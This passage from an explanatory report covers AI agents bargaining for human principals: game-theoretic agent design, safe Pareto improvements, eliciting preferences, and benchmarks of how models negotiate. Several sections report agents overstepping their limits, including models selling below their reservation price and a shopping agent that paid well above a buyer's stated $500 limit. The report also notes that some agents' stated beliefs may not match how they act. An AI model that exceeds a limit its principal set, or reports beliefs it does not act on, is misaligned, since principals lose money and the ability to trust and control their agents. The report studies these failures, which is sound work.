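Hard and soft agents have the same expected payoff when h, the probability that the other side chooses a hard agent, is 0.4, so each principal is willing to randomize. Both agents are hard 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and then the talks fail. Each side's expected payoff is 42, compared with 50 if both had chosen soft agents.

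Harder demands leave both sides worse off. If a hard agent takes 80 and leaves 20, the same calculation gives h = 0.6. Talks fail 36% of the time, and each side gets only 32 on average. Real principals may do better by following a custom of equal splits, or worse if each is confident that the other will yield.

### Changing the goal so that a clash does less harm

Giving an agent a somewhat different goal from its principal's can help both sides in some cases. A *surrogate goal* replaces part of the principal's goal with something she cares about less. The agent bargains as it otherwise would, but if negotiations break down, there is less damage to what she really values.

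*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a formal theory of instructions that work this way. A *Pareto improvement* leaves nobody worse off and, in the usual sense, makes somebody better off. It is *safe* if it leaves every principal at least as well off however the agents would have bargained, so the principals don't need to predict what their agents will do.

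The main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission that decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both countries are armed and both demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The payoffs are the same when neither country is armed, except that if both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while the other loses 5, so the commissions always arm if left to themselves.

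The countries can avoid war as follows:

1. They tell their commissions to consider only the unarmed options.
2. They tell the commissions to treat an unarmed clash as worth −3, although its real value is 1.
3. The commissions now face the same payoffs as in the armed game, so they should demand or refrain exactly when they would have done before.
4. If they would have gone to war, both countries now get 1 instead of −3. Every other result is unchanged.
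5. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one. Otherwise, a country could profit by arming against an unarmed neighbor.

The same device works for the hard and soft agents, where adding an arbitrator helps the principals only if the agents' goal differs from theirs. Suppose that after a clash, an arbitrator keeps 20 of the 100 as a fee and gives each side 40. If the agents count that 40, being hard is always better, since a hard agent gets 70 instead of 50 against a soft one and 40 instead of 30 against a hard one. Every negotiation then goes to arbitration, and each side gets 40, less than the 42 it could expect without an arbitrator. But if the agents still treat a clash as worth nothing, they remain hard only 40% of the time. Both are then hard in 16% of cases, which used to end in failure but now give each principal 40, so her expected result rises to 42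 + 0.16 × 40 = 48.4.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's results depend on two assumptions about how agents play. The first is that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the counterpart does, and that removing such options does not affect their other choices. The second is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and a rescaling of the payoffs from v to mv + b, with m positive.

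Sometimes only one side has to change its agent's goal. In another example, two robots share a resource. The first does best by stealing some of it, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust her robot's payoffs so that its other choices stay the same. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource.

A safe improvement is not always available, even when both sides could do better on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game that might end with 4 for one player and nothing for the other, or the reverse. If the two results are equally likely, each player expects 2, so an agreement that gave both 3 would be better on average. But it would not be safe, because the player who would have won 4 would get only 3.

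Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found more room for improvement when the players can make payments. One scheme brings in an outside investor. In the game with hard and soft agents, the principals could sell the investor a claim to the whole 100 if the agents clash, and commit to making a deal even then. A clash would still bring the two sides nothing, so the agents' incentives would not change. The claim is worth 16 on average, and if the principals sold it for that price and shared the money, each would expect 50.

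The principals must not commit to tough strategies before the sale, because that would raise the price of the claim, and the investor must have no influence over the talks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes. In these games, payments between the players made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did. The results show how often an improvement is mathematically possible, but not whether real principals could carry one out.

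### Can the principals trust the arrangement, and agree on one?

Credibility is the more serious problem. Suppose one principal secretly lets her agent count the arbitrator's 40, which makes that agent always hard, while the other agent is still hard 40% of the time. The cheat expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58. The honest principal expects only 34 and would have been better off without the arrangement.

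Oesterheld and Conitzer deal with cheating by having each principal submit a program that can read the other's code. If the two programs are identical, both follow the new instructions. If not, each program holds the other side to the lowest payoff it can force. This method is a poor fit for language models, because reading a model's code reveals little about the goals it will pursue. Even an honest principal cannot be sure that a model will treat a harmless clash as if it were a war.

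Later work relies less on inspecting goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's approach, the agents play a substitute game, for instance by writing down their choices and revealing them simultaneously. A binding agreement specifies what each side must then do for every pair of choices. A court or an escrow service could check that the parties kept to the agreement without knowing either agent's goal. The agents would still have to play the substitute game as they would have played the real one, and only experiments can establish whether language models do this.

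The principals also have to choose among possible improvements. One arbitrator could award 40 to each side, and another could award 55 to one and 25 to the other. Both awards beat a failed negotiation, so the parties could clash over the choice of arbitrator just as they did over the original 100. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty, but reply that a principal can accept whichever safe improvement the other side demands and still benefit when it removes the conflict. If the game is symmetric, a symmetric improvement may also be an obvious choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make the choice harder, because they let the parties shift gains between them.

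*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. One principal gets a payoff of 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, while the other gets 1 from the first and 3 from the second. A third slot gives each principal 1. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

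The proposed programs first work out what would happen if both sides bargained as usual. If the result is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make one side better off without hurting the other, each program announces a set of better outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the other program. The programs choose an outcome that appears in both sets, or keep the original result if there is none. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player loses nothing by accepting certain improvements, as long as she is sure that the other side will not punish her for being willing to accept them. When both players accept them, each gets at least what she would receive in the efficient agreement that is worst for her. In the example, each principal is sure of at least 1.

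That guarantee can be empty. If the parties can divide 100 however they like, giving everything to one side is efficient, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The analysis also assumes that the programs can read each other and that both sides know all the payoffs. Negotiators with hidden reservation values do not know which agreements would be better for both. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents that can disclose their private information conditionally, and gives conditions under which this leads to efficient results. Agents that cannot credibly disclose their limits still face the losses that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable.

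Safe improvements are also useful to people who design marketplaces. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare sets of rules when each could lead to several results. A platform can make rules visible and enforce them more easily than two strangers can, so this may be the more practical use.

### When both sides want to be fair

Talks can fail even if neither principal wants a tough agent. In the bicycle example, the buyer's agent might regard $80 as fair because it splits the surplus equally, while the seller's agent regards the usual market price of $90 as fair. Each agent accepts only a price it considers fair, so they do not trade, although both principals would have been happy with either price.

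Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, analyzed this problem with a game in which two players must choose the same concert, Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Three common standards of fairness lead to three answers:

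| Standard | What it maximizes | Choice | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the payoffs | Bach | 4 and 1 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff | Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
| Nash | Product of the payoffs | Toss a fair coin | 3 and 1.5 |

All three standards are impartial: swapping the players' names makes no difference. In a symmetric game, impartial standards all allow the same solution, such as tossing a coin that both players can see. They lead to different solutions when the players' positions differ, as a buyer's and a seller's nearly always do.

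Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated. In asymmetric games, their results were slightly worse when both used the same standard of fairness and much worse when they used different ones. In one of these games, which involved collecting coins, the most productive strategy favored one player, so an egalitarian solution let the other occasionally take an extra coin. Some agents mistook actions based on a different standard of fairness for cheating and punished the other player.

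As a remedy, the researchers gave agents a list of acceptable standards. When an agent noticed its counterpart following a different standard, it picked again from its list instead of punishing the counterpart. Coordination in the concert game then failed only if the two lists had no standard in common.

But an agent that accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian standard will end up following the egalitarian one against a counterpart that accepts nothing else. A principal can therefore gain by giving her agent a short list of acceptable standards, so she again faces the choice between a hard and a soft agent, this time over how firmly it insists on a particular standard of fairness. The agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly. When reservation values are hidden, an egalitarian agent cannot tell which price splits the surplus equally, and its counterpart has a reason to mislead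 it.

### Loyalty to the principal or shared gains

An agent that shares its principal's goal will act on concern for the counterpart's welfare if that concern is part of the goal. A buyer, for example, may want to do business with the seller again, or may dislike taking advantage of people. The dispute is over whether an agent should give the counterpart's welfare more weight than its principal does.

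Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's statement of US agency law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for a simulated principal, uses this standard. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, evaluates whether agents advance their principals' economic interests. There are also practical reasons for loyalty. An agent that concedes out of concern for the counterpart is spending its principal's money, and the principal may never find out. The agent also cannot see the counterpart's real needs, so trying to respond to them gives the counterpart a reason to plead hardship.

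Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) make the case for shared gains in *Position*. They model the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve and show that its equilibria can be bad for everyone. They argue for mediation that steers such systems towards social welfare.

In the earlier example, the buyer's agent makes one final offer for a $100 item, and the seller's cost is spread evenly from $0 to $100. If the agent gives each dollar of the seller's surplus a weight w compared with a dollar of the buyer's, its best offer is 100/(2 − w) dollars.

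| Weight on seller's surplus | Offer | Buyer's expected surplus | Seller's expected surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 0.2 | $55.56 | $24.69 | $15.43 | $40.12 |
| 0.5 | $66.67 | $22.22 | $22.22 | $44.44 |
| 1 | $100.00 | $0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

At a weight of 0.2, the buyer gives up only 31 cents on average and the seller gains $2.93, because a slightly higher offer lets some trades go through that would otherwise have failed. If every buyer's agent used that weight, someone who buys as often as she sells would see her average surplus per negotiation rise from $18.75 to $20.06.

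But she would do better, at $20.22, if her agent used a weight of zero while everyone else's stayed at 0.2. Every principal has the same incentive, so principals who choose the weight separately are unlikely to keep it at 0.2. That is a reason to leave the agents loyal and put concern for joint welfare into the rules of a marketplace, where all the parties can see it and know that it binds the others. Even then, not everyone would agree to the rule, because a company that only buys would lose 31 cents on each negotiation and get nothing back.

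## Finding out what the principal wants

So far, the bicycle buyer has known exactly what every deal is worth to her and has told her agent. Real principals rarely do both. A loyal agent that bargains well can still buy the wrong bicycle if it is mistaken about what she wants, which is why Baarslag and colleagues listed representing the principal accurately among the main challenges for autonomous negotiators.

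"What the principal wants" can mean several things. Her *stated preferences* are the ones she gives the agent. Her *reflective preferences* are the ones she would act on if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. A deal is *beneficial* if it leaves her better off, whether or not she would have chosen it.

### A stated maximum and a rare bicycle

Suppose the buyer, thinking of an ordinary used bicycle, tells her agent to pay no more than $100. The agent finds a rare 1970s racing bicycle priced at $130. She has admired this model for years and would pay up to $160 if the agent described it to her. The agent should leave it according to her stated preferences, but doing so costs her a surplus of $30 according to her reflective preferences. Buying it still might not benefit her, because the frame may be too small for her or she may need the money for rent.

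The agent has the principal's exact statement. It can predict what she would choose on reflection from her past purchases, or ask her. It may never learn whether the deal benefited her, since that depends on facts such as how often she rides the bicycle next year. But what she would choose and what would benefit her often differ only because she is missing a fact that the agent can supply. If the agent tells her that the frame is too small, she will probably change her mind. If she knows all the facts and still wants the bicycle, the agent has no good reason to treat its judgment of her interests as better than hers.

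The conflict between $100 and $160 is harder. She would approve of paying $130, which is a reason to pay it, but the agent can't easily tell whether she set her limit without thinking of rare bicycles or because of them. Someone who knows that she gets carried away by old racing bicycles may name $100 to stop herself from buying one. In that case, the limit reflects her considered preference, and her willingness to pay $160 is the impulse she wanted to guard against.

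Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the bicycle is worth $160 to its principal, and thinks that otherwise it is worth $100. If the agent pays $130 without asking her, she gains $30 with probability 0.8 and loses $30 with probability 0.2, an average gain of $18. If it asks her first and the seller waits, she gains $24 on average, because the agent buys only if the bicycle is worth $160 to her. If the seller won't wait, an agent that only maximised expected surplus would break the limit and buy, because an average gain of $18 is better than no deal.

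That is hard to accept, because the $100 is the most she has allowed the agent to spend as well as a clue to her tastes. If agents exceeded their limits whenever they were confident, principals would start to name lower limits than they meant, and the agents would know less than before. The limit stands until she changes it, so it seems better for the agent to use its guess about her reflective preferences when choosing among deals within the limit, and to tell her about the rare bicycle if it can.

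The agent could have avoided the problem by asking at the start whether she would pay more for a rare bicycle. But if only one search in 50 turns up such a bicycle, the question is worth about 48 cents (a 2% chance of an average gain of $24). The agent could ask about hundreds of equally unlikely cases, so even a careful principal with a careful agent will leave many preferences unstated.

### When a question is worth asking

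*Preference elicitation* means questioning a principal to learn how she ranks or values possible outcomes. Every question costs her some time and patience, so the agent needs a way to decide which ones to ask and when to stop. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, treat this as a decision problem. Their agent works as follows:

1. It holds a probability distribution over how much the principal values each possible deal, and estimates how likely the counterpart is to accept each one.
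2. It finds the best series of offers given what it currently believes, and calculates the expected result.
3. For each question it could ask, it goes through the possible answers. It works out how each answer would change its beliefs, finds the best series of offers again, and averages the results according to how likely the answers are.
4. It asks the question whose expected gain exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, it starts to bargain.

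The expected gain from a question is its *value of information*:

value of information = average best result after the answer − best result without asking

An answer from the principal is useful only if it changes the agent's offers, however much it teaches the agent about her preferences. Baarslag and Kaisers therefore reject the common method of asking about whatever the agent is most uncertain about. Only a few of the possible deals are likely to happen, so the agent doesn't need her opinion of the others.

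Knowing the bicycle buyer's maximum price may help her agent less than it expects. Suppose again that the agent makes one final offer and that the seller's cost is spread evenly from $0 to $100. The agent thinks the bicycle is equally likely to be worth $60 or $100 to her. Without asking, it does best to assume the average, $80, and offer $40, for an expected surplus of $16. After asking, it will offer $30 if her limit is $60, for an expected surplus of $9, or $50 if her limit is $100, for an expected surplus of $25. These average $17, so asking adds only $1, even though the two possible limits are $40 apart.

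Now suppose the seller offers a bicycle for $80 today or $70 next week. The bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer if she gets it next week. Getting it today is worth either an extra $20 to her or nothing extra, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. If the agent doesn't ask whether she is in a hurry, her average surplus is $10 with either offer. If it asks, she gets a surplus of $20 if she is in a hurry and $10 if she isn't, an average of $15. Asking is worth $5, five times as much as asking about her maximum price, because the agent chooses a different offer depending on her answer.

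In an example from Baarslag and Kaisers with two rounds of offers, Alice trades energy with her neighbors. Her agent can offer a neighbor part of her battery capacity now or some energy in 15 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the battery deal has a known value below 0.75, while the later deal could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1 with equal probability. The later deal is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent should offer it first. This order is best whatever the chances of acceptance, because if the neighbor refuses, the agent can still offer the battery deal in the second round.

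The agent can ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75 to her. If she says yes, its average value rises to 0.875, and the order of the offers stays the same. If she says no, it falls to 0.625. Suppose the battery deal is worth 0.7, and the neighbor would accept it with probability 0.9 and the later deal with probability 0.5. After a "no", the agent should offer the battery deal first. This change matters only if the neighbor would accept both deals, which has a probability of 0.45. In that case, it gains Alice 0.075 on average. Since she says no half the time, the question is worth 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.075, or about 0.017. If the battery deal were worth only 0.6, the agent would offer the later deal first after either answer, so the question would have no value.

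With more deals and rounds, the difficulty is the amount of calculation. If there are 100 possible deals and time for 10 offers, the agent could choose about 17 trillion sets of offers, and it would have to search them again for every answer to every question. Baarslag and Kaisers prove that a shorter method finds the best set. The agent adds one deal at a time, always the one that raises the expected result most, and orders the chosen deals with the principal's favorites first. In this example, that takes 955 comparisons.

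With this method, the agent looks only one question ahead. In the version of Alice's example where the battery deal is worth 0.6, an agent that got a "no" to the first question could then ask whether the later deal is worth more than 0.625. Another "no" would lower that deal's average value to about 0.56, and the agent would change the order of its offers. The first question is therefore useful as a step towards the second, but the agent never asks it because it doesn't plan for the second. Baarslag and Kaisers accept this limitation because planning for every possible series of questions is generally intractable. In their simulations, the method outperformed the benchmark strategies and was robust when some of its assumptions failed.

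They also assume that each deal has its own chance of acceptance, independent of the others, but a real seller who sees the demands falling may hold out for the next one. Somebody also has to put the principal's annoyance at being questioned on the same scale as her gains. If the agent underestimates that annoyance, it pesters her, and if it overestimates it, it guesses when it should ask. The decision is easier when one answer serves many deals. A question that gains a company $1 on a single order is well worth asking if the answer still holds for the next thousand.

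A language model can phrase any question and understand a reply such as "I'd rather not wait", so it can ask about preferences much more flexibly than a system that chooses questions from a fixed list. The main drawback of asking is still that it uses up the principal's patience. The model also needs to estimate what she might answer and how its next offer would change, and an instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" doesn't provide either estimate.

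In Project Deal, the office marketplace that Anthropic ran before Project Swap, Claude asked participants for tips on using the market. One of them wanted an agent that haggled like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Claude asked how dramatic it should be. This preference is real, but it concerns how the agent bargains, so a utility function that scores only finished deals cannot represent it. According to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*, one participant ended up with a duplicate of their own snowboard. Asking what participants already owned might have been more useful to that person.

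### Misreading a clear answer

Asking good questions does not help if the agent misreads the answers. In a set of online experiments on two-party negotiation, people acting as agents received their principal's preferences in words and in graphs. Although the information was unambiguous, most of them made errors in both the order of importance and the size of the scores when they wrote down their understanding of those preferences.

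The researchers measured errors in order by counting how often the human agent reversed or missed the ranking of two issues, or of two options within an issue. They measured errors in size by adding up the differences between the principal's scores and the agent's.

Suppose the bicycle buyer gives price 60 points, collection day 30 and the lock 10. Two human agents write down the following:

| Issue | Buyer's points | First agent | Second agent |
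|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Collection day | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Lock | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sum of differences | | 40 | 40 |

The second agent ranks the issues in the right order but can still make an expensive mistake. As before, the buyer's price score falls from 1 at $60 to 0 at $100. Suppose she can collect a bicycle today for $60 without a lock or for $80 with one. By her own points, the deal without the lock scores 90 and the deal with it scores 70. By the second agent's points, they score 75 and 80, so the agent spends an extra $20 on a lock that is worth less than $7 to her.

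Motivation seems to have some effect on accuracy. In the researchers' statistical model, participants' goals for the negotiation, such as learning something or getting a good result, had a direct effect on accuracy, but their intention to compete, collaborate or accommodate did not. Such a model is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that gave people different goals would be.

Software has an advantage here because it can copy a table of points without error. It loses that advantage when the principal describes her wishes in ordinary language, because a language model then has to reconstruct the weights much as the human agents did. As an easy precaution, the agent can state something its reconstructed weights imply and let her correct it. "I'd pay $20 more to get a lock" is easier for her to judge than a weight of 0.25.

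### What agents learned from a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well language-model agents could represent people after a short conversation. Employees in six offices (201 of them, according to Realtid's Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön*) each brought in a book to give away. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then pitched, haggled and made deals with the other participants' agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

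Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well their agents understood their preferences. The typical agent put 61% of pairs in the same order as the person did, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, while guessing would get 22 or 23. An agent that knew the right order for 22% of the pairs and guessed the rest would also average 61%.

Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is very unlikely to be luck. Agreement between two random rankings of ten books typically differs from 50% by about 12 percentage points, but an average over 201 people would differ by less than one point. But 61% is not much for an individual participant to rely on. If agents varied around 61% as much as random rankings vary around 50%, nearly one in five would have scored below 50%.

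The percentage also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, although confusing someone's fifth and sixth choices does little harm and confusing the first and tenth could ruin the trade. Even a perfect ranking would leave out how strongly a person prefers one book to another. Suppose an agent holds its principal's second choice and could risk it for a chance at the first. The agent should keep it if she would be almost as happy with the second, but even a small chance may be worth taking if she cares only about the first. The agent could find out by asking what chance of getting her favorite she would need before giving up her second choice.

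The agents traded well on the trading floor, but the market still fell short, which Anthropic attributes mostly to what the agents did not know about their participants. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

According to Realtid, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also look after everyone else's chances of getting a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved the result by about 0.12, six times as much.

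A book swap may understate how much a ruthless agent can gain, because there is no price to push down and a trade often suits both sides. Even so, participants with cooperative agents did slightly worse on average, a small loss they bore for other people's sake.

Realtid does not specify whose ranking the researchers used for these scores. If they used each participant's own ranking, the 0.02 and 0.12 measure what the participants gained. If they used the ranking that the agent inferred from the chat, the scores measure only how well the agents traded on those inferred preferences, and an agent could get a perfect trading score with a book that its principal would have ranked last.

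For a rough estimate of how much the choice of ranking could matter, suppose that 22% of the agents had exactly the right ranking and the others had a random one, which would give the same 61% average agreement, and that the score falls in equal steps from the best book to the worst. An improvement of 0.12 measured by the agents' rankings would then be only about 0.026 measured by the participants' own, because getting a book that a random ranking places higher does not benefit the participant on average. The gain would be larger if, as seems likely, most agents had a ranking that was partly right. A stronger model might also understand the same chat better, and a score based on the agents' own rankings would not measure that benefit.

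Project Swap suggests that the agents had more to gain from better information about their principals than from tougher instructions. However, the stakes were low, and the participants worked for the company that makes the model, so they may have been better than most people at telling it what they like. Realtid reports that the researchers propose certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

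Such a test would need a standard for what counts as understanding. The participants' own rankings are the natural choice, but the market was meant to give each person a book they would enjoy. People who rank books they haven't read are predicting what they will enjoy, and they can be wrong. To find out whether a trade was beneficial, someone would have to ask the participants again after the summer.

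## Whether language-model agents pursue the goal they are given

Even when a principal has explained exactly what she wants, her agent may not act on it. Researchers test this in language models by giving them a goal and a limit and watching them bargain, often thousands of times. In most of these experiments, the goal is the principal's own surplus.

Pursuing that goal takes three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. Suppose again that the buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $60. The buyer's agent must keep to its limit of $100. It should also infer the seller's type, here that he would probably take about $60, and use that estimate to get a better price. An agent that only keeps to its limit might pay $99, and so might one that estimates the seller's limit correctly but doesn't use the estimate.

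### Why the deal rate misleads

How often an agent makes a deal is the easiest thing to count but reveals little, as Zhang and colleagues show with TERMS-Bench, a test from May 2026. In it, a language model bargains over a single price with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart's moves follow fixed probability rules, and a second language model only puts them into words. The researchers therefore know the counterpart's reservation price, how urgently it needs a deal, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, but the agent sees none of this. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations. In 600 of them, the two sides' limits did not overlap, so the agent should have left without a deal.

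The table covers the other 1,200, where a deal was possible. Surplus is the agent's share of the gap between the two limits. The fixed rule is a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Surplus share per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
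| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The fixed rule ties for first place on deal rate alone. If a bicycle's seller would accept no less than $60 and its buyer would pay no more than $100, Claude Opus 4.6's share would be worth about $28 to the buyer, Doubao's about $21 and the fixed rule's about $15. GLM-5.1 lost more deals than Opus 4.6 but got more from each one, and ended up almost level. A single deal rate over all 1,800 negotiations would be an even worse measure, because it would count a deal as a success even when no good deal existed and the agent had to break its limit to get one.

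Whether 69% is a good result depends on the comparison. Opus 4.6 earned about 76% as much as a reference policy that Zhang and colleagues calculated using full knowledge of the simulator's rules, which neither the model nor a human negotiator would have. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school cases, compares models with people instead. It draws on 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations by language models, and it reports that frontier agents perform at MBA level. The two results are compatible, since trained people also earn less than they could.

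The ranking of models seems fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with those of 831 Amazon products, the order of the eleven models they retested changed little (a rank correlation of 0.90). In another test, of 192 purchases with resale values, fulfilment costs and overheads, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best fixed rule earned $48,776. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so the exact shares are dated, but the problem with the deal rate would apply to any model because it comes from the measure.

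### Keeping to the limit

Most of these models keep to a limit stated as a number. In the 600 negotiations where no good deal existed, twelve of the thirteen models Zhang and colleagues tested never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. A stricter count includes any offer beyond the agent's limit or outside the permitted price range, and any invalid move. Seven models had no such violations in 1,800 negotiations, while Qwen3.6-Plus had them in about 37, Grok 4.20 in 27 and GLM-5.1 in 24. An offer beyond the limit does no harm if the counterpart wants still more, but an agent can't count on that.

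How well an agent keeps to its limit also depends on its counterpart. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which five models played both buyer and seller against one another and against copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, including 200 for which no price suited both sides. On those 200, buyers almost never broke their limits, but sellers sometimes did. GPT-4.1 broke its limit most often as a seller, going below its reservation price in 2.3% of cases on average and in 11.5% (23 of 200) against OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below its limit to o3 in 9.5% of cases, while o3 never did so when selling to a copy of itself. A test against mild counterparts could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

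Yale University appears to have publicised this tournament in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relays a university notice about 15,000 simulated negotiations among "five leading AI models". The notice does not name the models, but its numbers match the tournament's, and most of the tournament's researchers work at Yale. The tournament used DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. All five date from the first half of 2025 and their developers have since released successors, so the tournament is better evidence about what makes a bargaining style work than about which current model bargains best.

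Careful instructions also partly explain the low violation rates. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt required each agent to identify its limit, recall it and calculate the gain before deciding. Few people would write such instructions for a personal shopping agent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically sold for $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, perhaps because it treated the discount as its goal and the $500 as a preference rather than a limit.

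Limits are also harder to keep when the agent has to work them out. GPT-4o-mini broke no limits in Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, but in the purchases with fulfilment costs and overheads, 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. The researchers included this old, small model as a weak reference point. Still, a firm's true reservation price often depends on costs that nobody has added up. Once someone adds them up, a short program outside the model can compare every offer with the total.

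### Working out the counterpart's position

In TERMS-Bench, the agent reports its beliefs about the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance as it bargains. A Bayesian agent, like the one in the bicycle example, would on average become more accurate as the replies came in. But for every frontier model, the combined error in these beliefs stayed level or grew over ten rounds, mostly because of mistakes about the counterpart's stance.

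Models with more accurate beliefs did not get better results, either. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error of the thirteen models, 0.212 on a scale where 0 is perfect, and captured 60.1% of the surplus. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest, 0.271, and captured 63.9%. One possible explanation is that a model does not base its next offer on the estimate it writes down. If so, the reported beliefs would be a poor guide to how much the model has learned.

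The agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) modelled the other side much better, but they had an easier task. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a car with ten contract terms, including price, delivery date, down payment and warranty. Each had its own private weights for the terms. In some conditions, the researchers gave an agent a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. They ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

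Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers had another language model extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from that text. The informed agents identified the counterpart's priorities early and accurately, but those priorities were listed in their prompt. The result shows that the agents kept track of information they were given, but not that they could have inferred it from the other side's offers. TERMS-Bench is a better test of that ability, and the models tested on it did poorly.

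### Turning knowledge into better terms

A seller who knows that a car buyer badly wants fast delivery might offer delivery in 10 days instead of 30 and ask for another $1,000. If fast delivery costs him only $200 to arrange, he gains $800, and the buyer may be better off too.

Cosentino and colleagues' agents usually responded to what the other side valued, but they did not reliably get something in return. The researchers scored every new offer on how far it moved towards what the agent believed the counterpart wanted, and on whether it also moved towards the agent's own top priorities. When only one side was informed, that side often made the concessions with less compensation.

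The final contracts reflect this. Each party's result is a score from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its ideal contract. Giving both sides the lists raised the sum of the two scores slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148. But the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell in every condition where at least one side had information. The contrast was sharpest when only the seller's agent was informed, which on average left its principal worse off than if the agent had known nothing about the buyer.

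The final contracts also depended much more on the first price that either side proposed than on the weights the researchers had assigned as the agents' objective. This is the most worrying result for anyone who writes such objectives. The agents stated sensible aims in their reasoning but then settled near the first price proposed.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by requiring each agent, before every offer, to name one term it would concede and one it would demand in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient. The agents seem to lack the skill of planning a series of exchanges, which a template for a single exchange does not provide. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may plan better.

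Some of Zhang and colleagues' results point the same way. All thirteen models captured less surplus from counterparts whose messages revealed their mood and bargaining posture than from counterparts whose messages revealed little. The gap ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, though for four models it could be due to chance. The more revealing messages should have helped the agents, because the messages never changed the counterpart's chosen price. The researchers think that warm messages led agents to concede too much. When eleven of the models were retested with Amazon's prices to refer to, they lost less surplus in this way.

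Zhang and colleagues also reran negotiations, giving the agent either the exact Bayesian probabilities of the counterpart's possible types or the type itself. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its normal results and those of the reference policy, while knowing the type closed the rest. Even when GPT-4o-mini was told the type, 98% of its gap remained. In further tests that exposed hidden information about the simulator, frontier agents closed only a limited part of the gap.

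A separate program that estimates the seller's limit may help a language-model agent more if it also calculates the offer and leaves the conversation to the model. The 1% figure suggests that some models would gain little from the probabilities alone.

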